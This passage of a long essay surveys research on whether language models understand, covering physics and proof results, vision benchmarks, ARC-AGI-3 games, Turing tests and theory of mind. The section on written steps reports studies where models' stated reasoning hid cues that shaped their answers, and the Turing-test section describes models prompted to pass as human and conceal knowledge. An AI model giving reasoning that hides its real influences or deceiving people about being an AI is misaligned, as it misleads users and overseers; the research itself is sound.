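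Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models agreed with themselves, by asking each model to produce an example and later to judge it. With the doubling undone, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini about 2% of the time. In another test, models wrote new questions related to one they had answered correctly, answered them and then graded the answers. o3-mini's failure rate on this test was 33%, higher than GPT-4o's 23%. The researchers treat each disagreement as a misunderstanding of the concept, but some could be slips. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to say how you are related to someone if your father's grandfather and their mother's grandfather were brothers, a question that many people who know what a cousin is would get wrong.

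These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so we can infer little about current ones from the percentages. The study's more lasting lesson is that we can't infer from a model's definition of a concept that it can also apply the concept, as we usually would with a person. Definitions are common in text, so a model can produce one from memory, while applying the concept to a new poem may depend on quite different mechanisms.

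### People also reason by content

Human reasoning also depends on more than the logical form of a problem. Consider the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since dogs also need water and aren't flowers. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologists Evans, Barston and Pollard, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and only 10% when it was not. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) found similar effects in language models, which did better on several reasoning tasks when the logical answer was also believable.

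A model's failure on a reworded problem doesn't by itself show that it lacks an ability that people have. We need to know how people do on both versions.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A reasoning model writes out steps that are natural to read as a record of how it reached its answer. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) objects to the word "reasoning", arguing that its standard definitions don't fit what transformers compute. Researchers can test what the steps do, whatever we call them.

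Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models several multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on the next question and wrote plausible reasons that never mentioned the pattern. Researchers at Anthropic (2025) put hints to the answer in their questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

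The written steps can therefore leave out something that influenced the answer, but the model may still use them to reach it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, and found that this often changed the answer on some tasks and rarely on others. In the workspace experiments, writing out steps partly made up for the loss of silent reasoning. A long calculation may need more successive steps than a model's layers can perform in one pass, so written steps may be necessary for hard questions even if they make no difference on easy ones.

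A model can also reach a result without justifying it. GPT-5.6 Sol got 31 parts wrong on Zhang and colleagues' published derivations, and 20 of those answers were incomplete or unsupported. In some of them, it stated a result without the derivation the problem asked for.

### Fifty unpublished physics problems

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked specialists in theoretical physics for the hardest problems they could think of whose answers were easy to check, impossible to guess and unpublished. Many contributors altered a calculation from one of their recent papers so that knowing the old answer would not help. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and other physicists much longer. Five agents tried each problem without hints. With web search, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved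 46. The researchers initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the experts then found errors in their own solutions.

The weaker agents made some of the mistakes that sceptics would expect. One problem involves adapting a published black hole calculation from five dimensions to four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the published formulas unchanged, while Astra and Opus adapted the calculation correctly. But on another problem, Opus took its starting conditions from a relevant paper it had consulted, although the question specified different ones. Without web access, it used the correct conditions.

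Without web search, Astra solved 46 problems, even though many of them depend on formulas from papers that the agents hadn't been given. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. They describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which applies known techniques to a new case. This work is arguably close to the training data, but someone who remembers the five-dimensional formulas still has to work out which parts change, solve the new equations numerically and avoid errors. Physicists do much the same in their everyday work, which would also count as interpolation if this does.

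The study ran each agent only once on each problem in each condition, and some answers may have leaked because some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems. The one problem that no agent solved asks for an equation that produces a given curve, and its solution involves some play on the terms of the question. Chandra and colleagues also say, from experience rather than measurement, that agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier but equally interesting one when stuck.

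Flaws in other physics tests may partly explain the low scores on them. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who re-graded leading benchmarks found broken evaluations and scores close to the maximum.

### Proofs that nobody had

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) had judged AI models to be "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The results made that judgment hard to maintain, at least for problems that someone had already stated precisely.

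The conjecture concerns puzzles in which we have to colour the dots in a network, and each line between two dots specifies which colour at one end goes with each colour at the other. If we can satisfy every line, we can easily find a solution by picking a colour for one dot, following the lines, and starting again with another colour if there is a clash. The conjecture is that the problem becomes extremely hard if we can satisfy only *nearly* all the lines. With enough colours, it would be NP-hard even to tell such a network from one where we can satisfy hardly any lines, which means that no efficient method would exist unless a large family of notoriously hard problems all have one.

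The proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had so far understood almost none of the 372 proofs. He quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards proving the conjecture for years. Proofs in this area typically record each choice of colour in a redundant code, so that a test can catch inconsistencies by reading only a few symbols. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI's proof uses a completely new code, with a "crazy recursive construction" unlike the codes researchers normally use. She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't rule out using that work. She still suspects there may be a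 proof with a more natural code.

Human experts were close behind the AI. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three of them rushed to publish their own milestone result after hearing rumours of the AI's proof.

Another result contradicted what many experts believed. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps for large n. The method taught in school gives ω = 3, and researchers had spent decades lowering that exponent. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls often hearing colleagues say with extreme confidence that the true value was 2. OpenAI's models proved that it is exactly 9/4. A system that repeated the prevailing opinion in its training text would have answered 2. Aaronson was most surprised that AI could prove any lower bound above 2. He had not expected that to be much easier than resolving P versus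 NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

The ideas in the Navier–Stokes proof are more familiar. These equations describe the flow of fluids, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved, with heavy use of AI, that it can, even when no outside force acts on the fluid. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) notes that they followed one of the routes that experts expected to work, finding a flow that repeats itself on ever smaller scales. If u(x, t) is the velocity in one solution, then λu(λx, λ²t) is also a solution for any positive λ. With λ = 2, the copy is half the size and twice as fast, and it takes a quarter of the time. If each stage of a flow is such a copy of the one before,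 the speed doubles at every stage, and if the first stage takes one second, infinitely many stages take only 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to construct a flow that approximately repeats itself in this way, then proved that there is an exact solution near it.

Earlier proofs by the same pair, for related equations with an outside force, also extended a method developed by people. Tao (2026) explained at the time that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build such flows by repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples, which the larger flow then amplifies.

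Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which an internal Anthropic model produced in November, is at the other extreme. It consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean and has no version written for people. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) mocks an old dismissive name for language models. Tao reports that, on a very early analysis, the proof seems to rely on the full power of modern theories in number theory and geometry. If so, the model has combined a great deal of existing mathematics, though people can't yet tell how new the proof's central ideas are.

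### From a new proof to understanding

A model can't have copied a proof that didn't exist, and a long proof is hard to bluff because one invalid step ruins it. These results refute the view that language models only retrieve and lightly edit what they have read. They also count heavily against the sceptical hypothesis as a claim about the best current systems, unless "near the training data" includes new codes that surprise the leading specialists. The models do build on known techniques, as human mathematicians do.

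A sceptic might attribute the proofs to search on a huge scale. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Buckmaster compared OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which allowed an outside force, to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue won largely by examining enormous numbers of positions, and few people would say that it understood chess as Kasparov did. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours.

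Blind search could not have found these proofs. If each step offered just ten options, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible hundred-step proofs, and real proofs offer many more options, including the invention of new definitions. Something has to propose steps that are far better than random ones. Search and checking can make up for unreliability. If a single attempt has one chance in a thousand of producing a valid proof, and 10,000 agents each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%, and Lean can identify a valid proof. A successful proof shows that the model can sometimes reason its way to it, but not how often it fails.

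The physics results have the opposite weakness, because those problems needed only known techniques. But search can't explain the 49 correct answers out of 50, since Astra made one attempt at each problem and had no program to check its final answer. Neither familiarity nor luck alone can easily explain both kinds of evidence. The evidence doesn't show that one system is both highly original and highly reliable on the same problem.

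A network that proposes steps and a program that rejects the bad ones may together do what neither could do alone, so it also matters which system gets the credit. People rely on outside checks too, such as pencil and paper or colleagues who find their mistakes, so needing a checker doesn't show a lack of understanding. But expert mathematicians were also involved in the Alpöge and Buckmaster proofs, which makes those proofs weaker evidence about what a model understands by itself.

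Mathematicians usually expect someone who understands a proof to be able to explain why it works. The Unique Games paper explains this badly. But when Moshkovitz asked Astra what the central test in the proof guarantees, it combined claims from across the paper into reasonable statements. This is only one anecdote, and reading a proof is different from finding one, but it suggests that a badly written paper is poor evidence that a model can't explain the ideas in it.

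Explanation matters to mathematicians because they want ideas they can reuse. Five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He noted that the answer itself would make little difference to practical work such as weather prediction.

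## Seeing and dealing with the physical world

A language model that reasons well may still give wrong answers about what is in a photograph, because the photograph has to be converted before it reaches the model, and the conversion can lose detail. Proofs and word problems avoid this loss because the model receives them as text, exactly as someone wrote them.

### How an image enters the model

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue. In the most common design, a program cuts the grid into square patches. For example, an image of 224 × 224 pixels can be cut into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each containing 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A separate network, the vision encoder, multiplies each patch's numbers by a learned matrix, adds a vector for the patch's position, and combines information across patches through attention. Another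 learned step converts the results into vectors the same size as the language model's token vectors. The language model then processes them alongside the user's question. If the question contains the word "mugs", attention can draw in information from the patches that show mugs when the model processes that word.

Detail in an image can be lost at several points. Many systems first shrink large images. If a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shrinks to 1,000, a letter 12 pixels high becomes 3 pixels high, which is too small to read. Encoders often learn by matching images to captions, and a caption like "coffee on a table" doesn't train the encoder to record which of seven mugs is steaming. The language model may also fail to use a detail that the vectors contain, just as Pythia-70M had plural features that didn't affect its verbs. Developers rarely publish the designs of commercial models, so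 when one misreads a picture, outsiders usually can't tell where the detail was lost.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Of these, 316 include an image and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The models had to answer without web search or code.

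One question shows a neon sign and requires the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is "green; yellow; white; blue; blue". A model has to find the five words, put them in order, count to the third letter of each and identify its colour. If it miscounts by one place, it will read the colour of a neighbouring letter. The image patches don't line up with the letters, so one patch may contain parts of two letters in different colours. All five colours have to be right, so a model that got each one right 98% of the time would get the whole answer right only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵).

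The questions come in families of four. Each family has an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but need the same reasoning. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also used a much stricter measure, in which they asked each question four times and credited a model with a family only if all 16 answers were correct. The best five averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

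The chance of at least one mistake grows over 16 answers, so the drop from 98% to 86% looks worse than it is. Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the questions, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It did so in 92.4%, so most of its mistakes must fall in a few families, and it is very dependable on the others. Given four attempts, each of the best five models solved every family at least once, which suggests that they have the necessary abilities but don't always use them successfully.

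### What "easy for people" means here

The exam doesn't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had got wrong. They began with embarrassing failures that people had shared on social media, sorted them by the skill involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models available in May and June 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that failing it would look absurd. There may be a great many easy questions that all five models reliably answer, and the exam leaves them out.

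Of the five models used for this screening, two were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If a company's new models share the weaknesses of its old ones, the exam may be slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's, which took the top two places on a single try.

Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that four people tried the original questions and averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, and that at least three of them answered each question in the final set correctly. The best models did better than that average, which is a bit surprising. If the average covers the final set, one of the four people, not always the same one, gave a wrong answer on about 37% of the questions. Presumably these were mostly careless slips, which people might well correct on a second look. But nobody tested whether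 people could give 16 correct answers in a row, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%. The exam is good evidence that models fail in places where we don't expect it, but not that the best ones fail more often than people do.

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. This is partly because 58% of the questions have images, but even allowing for that, a question with an image produced on average at least about twice as many errors as one without. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text, as we would expect if the necessary detail often never reaches the part of the system that reasons.

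### Harder tests of seeing

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. Three people had to solve each question independently and agree on the answer, and the researchers removed questions that a model could answer without the picture. GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models tested, but it got only 65.6% of the questions right, even though one correct answer in three tries was enough. It scored 83.4% on noticing fine differences and 27.5% on counting, the highest counting score of the eight.

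Its close relative GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on the First Exam, on a single try. The newer model may see better, but much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose their questions. Su and colleagues threw out questions that models had already mastered, while Kelly and colleagues screened theirs against older models. Neither percentage measures how well models see in everyday use, but the two studies found similar weaknesses, with counting high on both lists.

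*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) reports how 39 MLLMs (language models that also accept images) scored on tests of human cognitive abilities. GPT-5.5 came first with 55.9%, well below human scores. Models did fairly well on memory and worst on visualisation and spatial reasoning. On a test of whether two pictures show the same object, most models scored 30% to 60%, where guessing would give 3.13%. The paper's interpretation of such middling scores as a lack of "genuine reasoning capabilities" seems too strong. A guessing rate of 3.13% is 1 in 32, the chance of guessing five yes-or-no answers correctly in a row. If the test works that way, a model that scored 30% to 60% was right on about 79% to 90% of the individual comparisons. That is poor for such an easy task, but it looks more like unreliable sight than an inability to compare things.

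Models sometimes make the same mistake every time they are asked a question. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a test of what people grasp from a scene without thinking about it. One question shows a photograph of horses pulling ploughs and asks whether the chains are bearing the plough's weight as it drags. They are, because they are taut, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered on all three attempts that the chains hang slack. All three models also said that a library shelf had no room for two more books, although it had gaps. The models seem to miss physical facts that are visible in the pictures, and repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the errors.

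Some of Elorian's answers are disputable, though. For a landscape painting, its answer is that a traveller with two dogs entered from the bottom edge, while the models said the lower left. For another picture, its answer is that the people around an aircraft are crew because the access panels are open, but visitors can stand next to an open panel too. Elorian also picked these examples for display, so they show what kinds of mistake occur but not how common they are.

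### Games without instructions

The physical world also responds to what we do, and a still picture can't test whether a model can learn from its responses. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games released in March 2026, comes closer to doing so. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe the games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026). The player receives a 64 × 64 grid of numbers standing for 16 colours, and a set of permitted actions. Nobody explains the rules, the goal or even which coloured squares belong to the same object, so the player has to try actions and see what changes.

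The score compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with the number needed by people who were also new to the game. A system gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the human baseline. People can solve all of the games.

| Date in 2026 | System | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Semi-private | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.78% |
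| July | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with the Schema program | Public | 99% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | Semi-private | 99.9% |

Part of this rise comes from changes to the test set-up rather than better models. In the standard set-up, a model loses its private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it chose to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when the company let it keep that reasoning and condense the record when it grew too long. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the standard set-up. A person who forgot after every move why they had made it would also play badly, so the low scores in July were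 partly due to forgetting.

Zeng and colleagues went further with Schema, a program that makes a model work the way a physicist does. The model writes the rules of the game as computer code, runs the code to check whether it reproduces everything that has happened so far, corrects it, and then uses it to plan. This raised the public score to about 99% without changing the models' weights, although Schema used a second model to rerun the games that went badly and kept the better result. Some of the credit belongs to the people who designed this method.

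ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra worked out the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of the game and plan its actions. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is much stronger evidence of a usable world model than a model's ability to make legal moves in Othello, because Astra had to discover both the rules and the goal during play, then use the rules to reach the goal.

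Much smaller systems can now do much of this. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available model, one graphics card and no internet access. The system tested its guesses with short runs of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. Frieder did not train the model's weights on the test games, so whatever the system learned about them was in those files and in the text it was processing.

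GPT-6 Astra plays unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people but gets nearly three quarters of the counting questions in HumanSightBench, a picture test, wrong. The simplest explanation is that the games supply the scene as exact numbers, so the model receives it without losing any information. If so, the models' main weakness in these tests is perception, and they are better at working out how a world behaves once they have an accurate description of it. But the game worlds are also small and, unlike the physical world, stay still until the player makes a move.

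### LeCun's case against learning from text

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that language models are the wrong starting point for understanding the physical world. In a 2022 interview, he gave the example that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He thought that no text explains this, because it is too obvious to write down, and that even a vastly larger language model would therefore never learn it.

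LeCun also compares amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

A small child has already taken in roughly as much data through the eyes alone as there is in the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. Text must therefore leave out most of what the child knows about how things move.

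One objection is that bytes are a poor measure of information, because one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, while a sentence can sum up years of observation. LeCun replies that this repetition is useful, because a system can learn from video only if some parts of it can be predicted from others. People blind from birth are a harder case for the argument about vision, because they know that pushing a table also moves the things on it. But they learned this partly by pushing things, so their knowledge doesn't show that text alone would have been enough.

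What LeCun wants instead is a system that learns to predict what happens next, especially as a result of its own actions. Predicting every pixel would be wasteful. In a film of a car approaching a junction, nobody can predict how each leaf in the background will flutter, and it doesn't matter. LeCun therefore proposes predicting a summary. An encoder E turns the present frame x and a later frame y into vectors, and a predictor P estimates the second vector from the first and the action a. Training reduces

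error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The encoder can then drop the leaves and keep the car. But an encoder that gave every frame the same vector would have an error of zero, so training has to include something that prevents this.

Two results from Meta in 2025 support the approach. In the first, researchers used a method from infant research to compare possible events with impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. A network of this kind, trained on ordinary video, made larger prediction errors on the impossible events, which distinguished them from the possible ones with accuracy well above chance. Networks that predicted pixels were closer to chance, as were the language models of the time that accepted video.

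For the second result, Meta trained a network called V-JEPA 2 to control robot arms, using more than a million hours of video and then fewer than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. To move a cup, the system starts with a picture of the cup in its intended position. It represents this picture and the predicted outcomes of many possible movements as vectors, makes the movement whose vector is closest to the picture's, and then repeats the process with a new camera image. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it successfully picked up and placed objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, which is impressive for so little robot training but worse than a four-year-old would do.

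### What text turned out to teach

LeCun's prediction about the table was wrong, as chatbots soon answered that question and many variations on it correctly. Few people write "objects on a table move with the table", but plenty of stories mention someone who bumps into a table and spills the coffee. A model can learn the fact from such descriptions of its consequences. Models can learn more advanced physics too. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems stated in words.

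Text also helps robots. In 2023, Google DeepMind took a model trained on text and images from the web and trained it further to write out a robot's movements as tokens. In unfamiliar situations, this model, RT-2, succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model trained only on robot data. When told to pick up the extinct animal, RT-2 picked up a toy dinosaur, using knowledge that recordings of robot arms don't contain. The web data helped it choose what to pick up, but it could only make the kinds of movement it had seen in robot data. These robot results are one to three years old, and newer machines may well do better.

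The strong form of LeCun's argument, that text can't teach how physical things behave, therefore looks false. A weaker form, that text alone isn't enough for seeing and handling things, is still fairly plausible. Language models can predict what happens to a cup on a pushed table, but they need training on images and movements to see the cup or catch it, and so far that training has given them less reliable abilities than text has. LeCun may also be right that predicting the results of actions is essential. But Astra did this in the ARC games by writing down rules and planning with them, so a system that started from text can apparently learn to do it, at least in games made of coloured squares.

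## Imitating people and inferring what they mean

People act on beliefs that may be false, and they often mean something other than what they say, so a system that converses as people do has to allow for both. The rules of a puzzle game, by contrast, stay the same whatever anyone believes about them.

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. Both try to convince the judge that they are human. The machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart.

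### The three-party Turing test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this game with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. The judge had two chat windows side by side, with a person in one and an AI system in the other, and could write anything in messages of up to 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which one was the human, rate their confidence and give a reason. Each participant played four rounds as the judge and four as the human witness.

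One of the AI systems was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows handwritten rules. The others were language models. They were told that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human. Their prompt also included useful background, such as recent news. Some also received a persona to play, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge picked the AI as the human.

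| AI system | Undergraduate judges | Online judges | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Each game paired a machine with a person, so 50% means judges couldn't tell them apart. Judges picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human nearly three times as often as they picked the real person. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA.

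Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute games. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better or worse.

Judges seldom asked the kind of question Turing had in mind. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, but made small talk in 61% and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were mostly about style ("they had a typo") or how smoothly the conversation went. Judges who typed something bizarre, or told the witness to ignore its instructions, were right most often, though few tried this and they may have been better judges anyway. One of the best clues that a witness was human was a lack of knowledge that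 any AI should have, so a model has to hide some of its knowledge to pass.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, or fails to fit the judge's idea of an AI. Some judges thought ELIZA was the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be a machine. This also explains how a machine can beat real people, who differ in how closely they match the judge's idea of a human. The human witnesses might have won more often if they had been told to act like a shy 19-year-old.

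The result still reflects more than style. The persona supplied the slang, but GPT-4.5 had to apply it to whatever the judge wrote. The test shows that a model can keep up a casual conversation for 15 minutes without being identified as a machine. The judges hardly tested the abilities examined in earlier sections, such as solving new problems or tracking a changing situation.

### Clues that the judges missed

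A judge can fail to tell a human from a machine because the two write alike, or because the judge overlooks the differences. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations. They collected written answers to questions about short stories that involve deception, irony or misunderstanding, and kept only the correct ones. They then showed more than 3,800 people one human answer and one AI answer each, and gave the same pairs to GPT models. Some judges had to pick the human's answer, and others had to pick the AI's.

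The differences were there to find. A simple statistical classifier that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy, and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. Zhao and colleagues measured the judges' success as

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Hits are how often a judge chose the first answer when it was right, false alarms are how often they chose it when it was wrong, and z converts each rate into standard deviations. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. When people had to pick the human's answer, they scored 1.10 if the other answer came from GPT-4 but only 0.27 if it came from GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 2.01 when it judged the same GPT-5 pairs. Many people still treated a long answer as a sign of AI, which worked for GPT-4 but not for GPT-5.

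GPT-5 was worse than people at explaining its choices. It named many of the features it used but sometimes got their direction wrong. For example, it reported treating greater detail as a sign of AI, although it actually treated detail as a sign of a human when making its choices.

Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave automated judges 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The original human judges had been right in 55% of these games. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that judges text by how probable each word would be for a language model, was right in 89%. Claude's accuracy fell from 96% to 59% when the models being judged had been given personas, but GPTZero's hardly changed. Against ELIZA, whose text doesn't come from a language model, GPTZero was right in only 59% of games, while Claude was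 always right. The automated judges are newer than the models they judged and may have trained on text from them, which could have helped.

So in these experiments, "indistinguishable from a human" means that ordinary people could not tell the difference while chatting. The best judge was a program with no model of minds, so skill at spotting machines is poor evidence of understanding people.

### Sounding human

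Voice systems were much less convincing. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded short conversations between people and nine of these systems, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. By September 2025, 397 listeners had made 2,968 judgements about whether a speaker was human or machine. They judged the systems human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for people speaking English and 70% for people speaking Chinese.

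Listeners heard one recording at a time and couldn't ask questions, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for typed chat. The set-up also favoured the machines in several ways, because the researchers evened out the pauses, left out many human conversations with interruptions, and discarded recordings in which a system admitted to being an AI. Raters scored the systems close to people on logical coherence and on remembering what had been said. Listeners recognised the systems by their mechanical rhythm, missing hesitations and breaths, and weak emotional expression, which are problems with sounding human more than with following the conversation.

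### One story and one changed word

GPT-4.5's poor results without a persona are more relevant to understanding. It was given the goal but had to work out for itself what a judge would expect of a human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models are better at appearing human than at working out how to do so. Psychologists call the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend "theory of mind".

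Researchers usually test whether language models can infer what people believe by using stories about false beliefs. In one story, a woman finds a bag that she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn, but the label says "chocolate", and she can't see inside. To work out what she thinks is in the bag, the reader has to set aside the knowledge that it contains popcorn. The woman has only the label to go on, so she thinks it contains chocolate.

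Now suppose that the bag is transparent. The label is still wrong, but the woman can see the popcorn, so she has no false belief. According to Keller and Eisenmann, Tomer Ullman made changes like this in 2023. He found that GPT-3.5, which passed the original tests, often failed the altered ones, answering as if the original story still applied.

Other early results were also mixed. Michal Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. But another team used a program to search for difficult stories by varying who enters, leaves, moves things or passes on news. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) recount in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that GPT-4o got 9% right on those stories and Llama-3.1-70B got none. Adults sometimes fail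 altered stories as well.

Later models do much better on the altered stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes and gave them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes the label himself, and then reads the words "nike shoes". Without reasoning first, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, but it corrected itself when asked why. Claude got full marks on 10 of the 14 questions with reasoning switched on, compared with 4 without it.

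Every model failed one of the alterations, in which Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues marked this wrong because someone who pictures the room will notice that the flower lies on top of the chest, not inside it, so Adu will presumably see that it has moved. Claude may have been following the familiar plot, as GPT-3.5 did. But since all the models answered incorrectly, the wording may also have left the scene unclear.

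De Haan and colleagues think the reasoning models are more reliable at finding answers that earlier models could already reach some of the time. They don't think the reasoning models have acquired a new kind of social ability. Claude's second thoughts about the shoe box fit that explanation.

### Hints, irony and awkward remarks

"It's cold in here" can be a request to close the window. The philosopher Paul Grice explained that listeners work this out by assuming the speaker is trying to be truthful, informative and relevant. When the literal meaning doesn't fit that assumption, they look for one that does.

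In the largest early comparison with people, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave the same tests to language models and to 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognising indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection. *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* adds that it matched or beat them on irony. GPT-4 did badly only on the test of faux pas, such as when a guest calls the curtains ugly without knowing that the host has just bought them. LLaMA2, a weaker model, beat people on that test.

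Both faux pas results were misleading. Follow-up experiments suggested that GPT-4 could infer what the speaker didn't know but gave overly cautious answers that didn't commit to a conclusion. LLaMA2 seems to have been biased towards answering that the speaker was unaware. In a faux pas the speaker is unaware, so this bias produces the right answer whether or not the model has understood the story.

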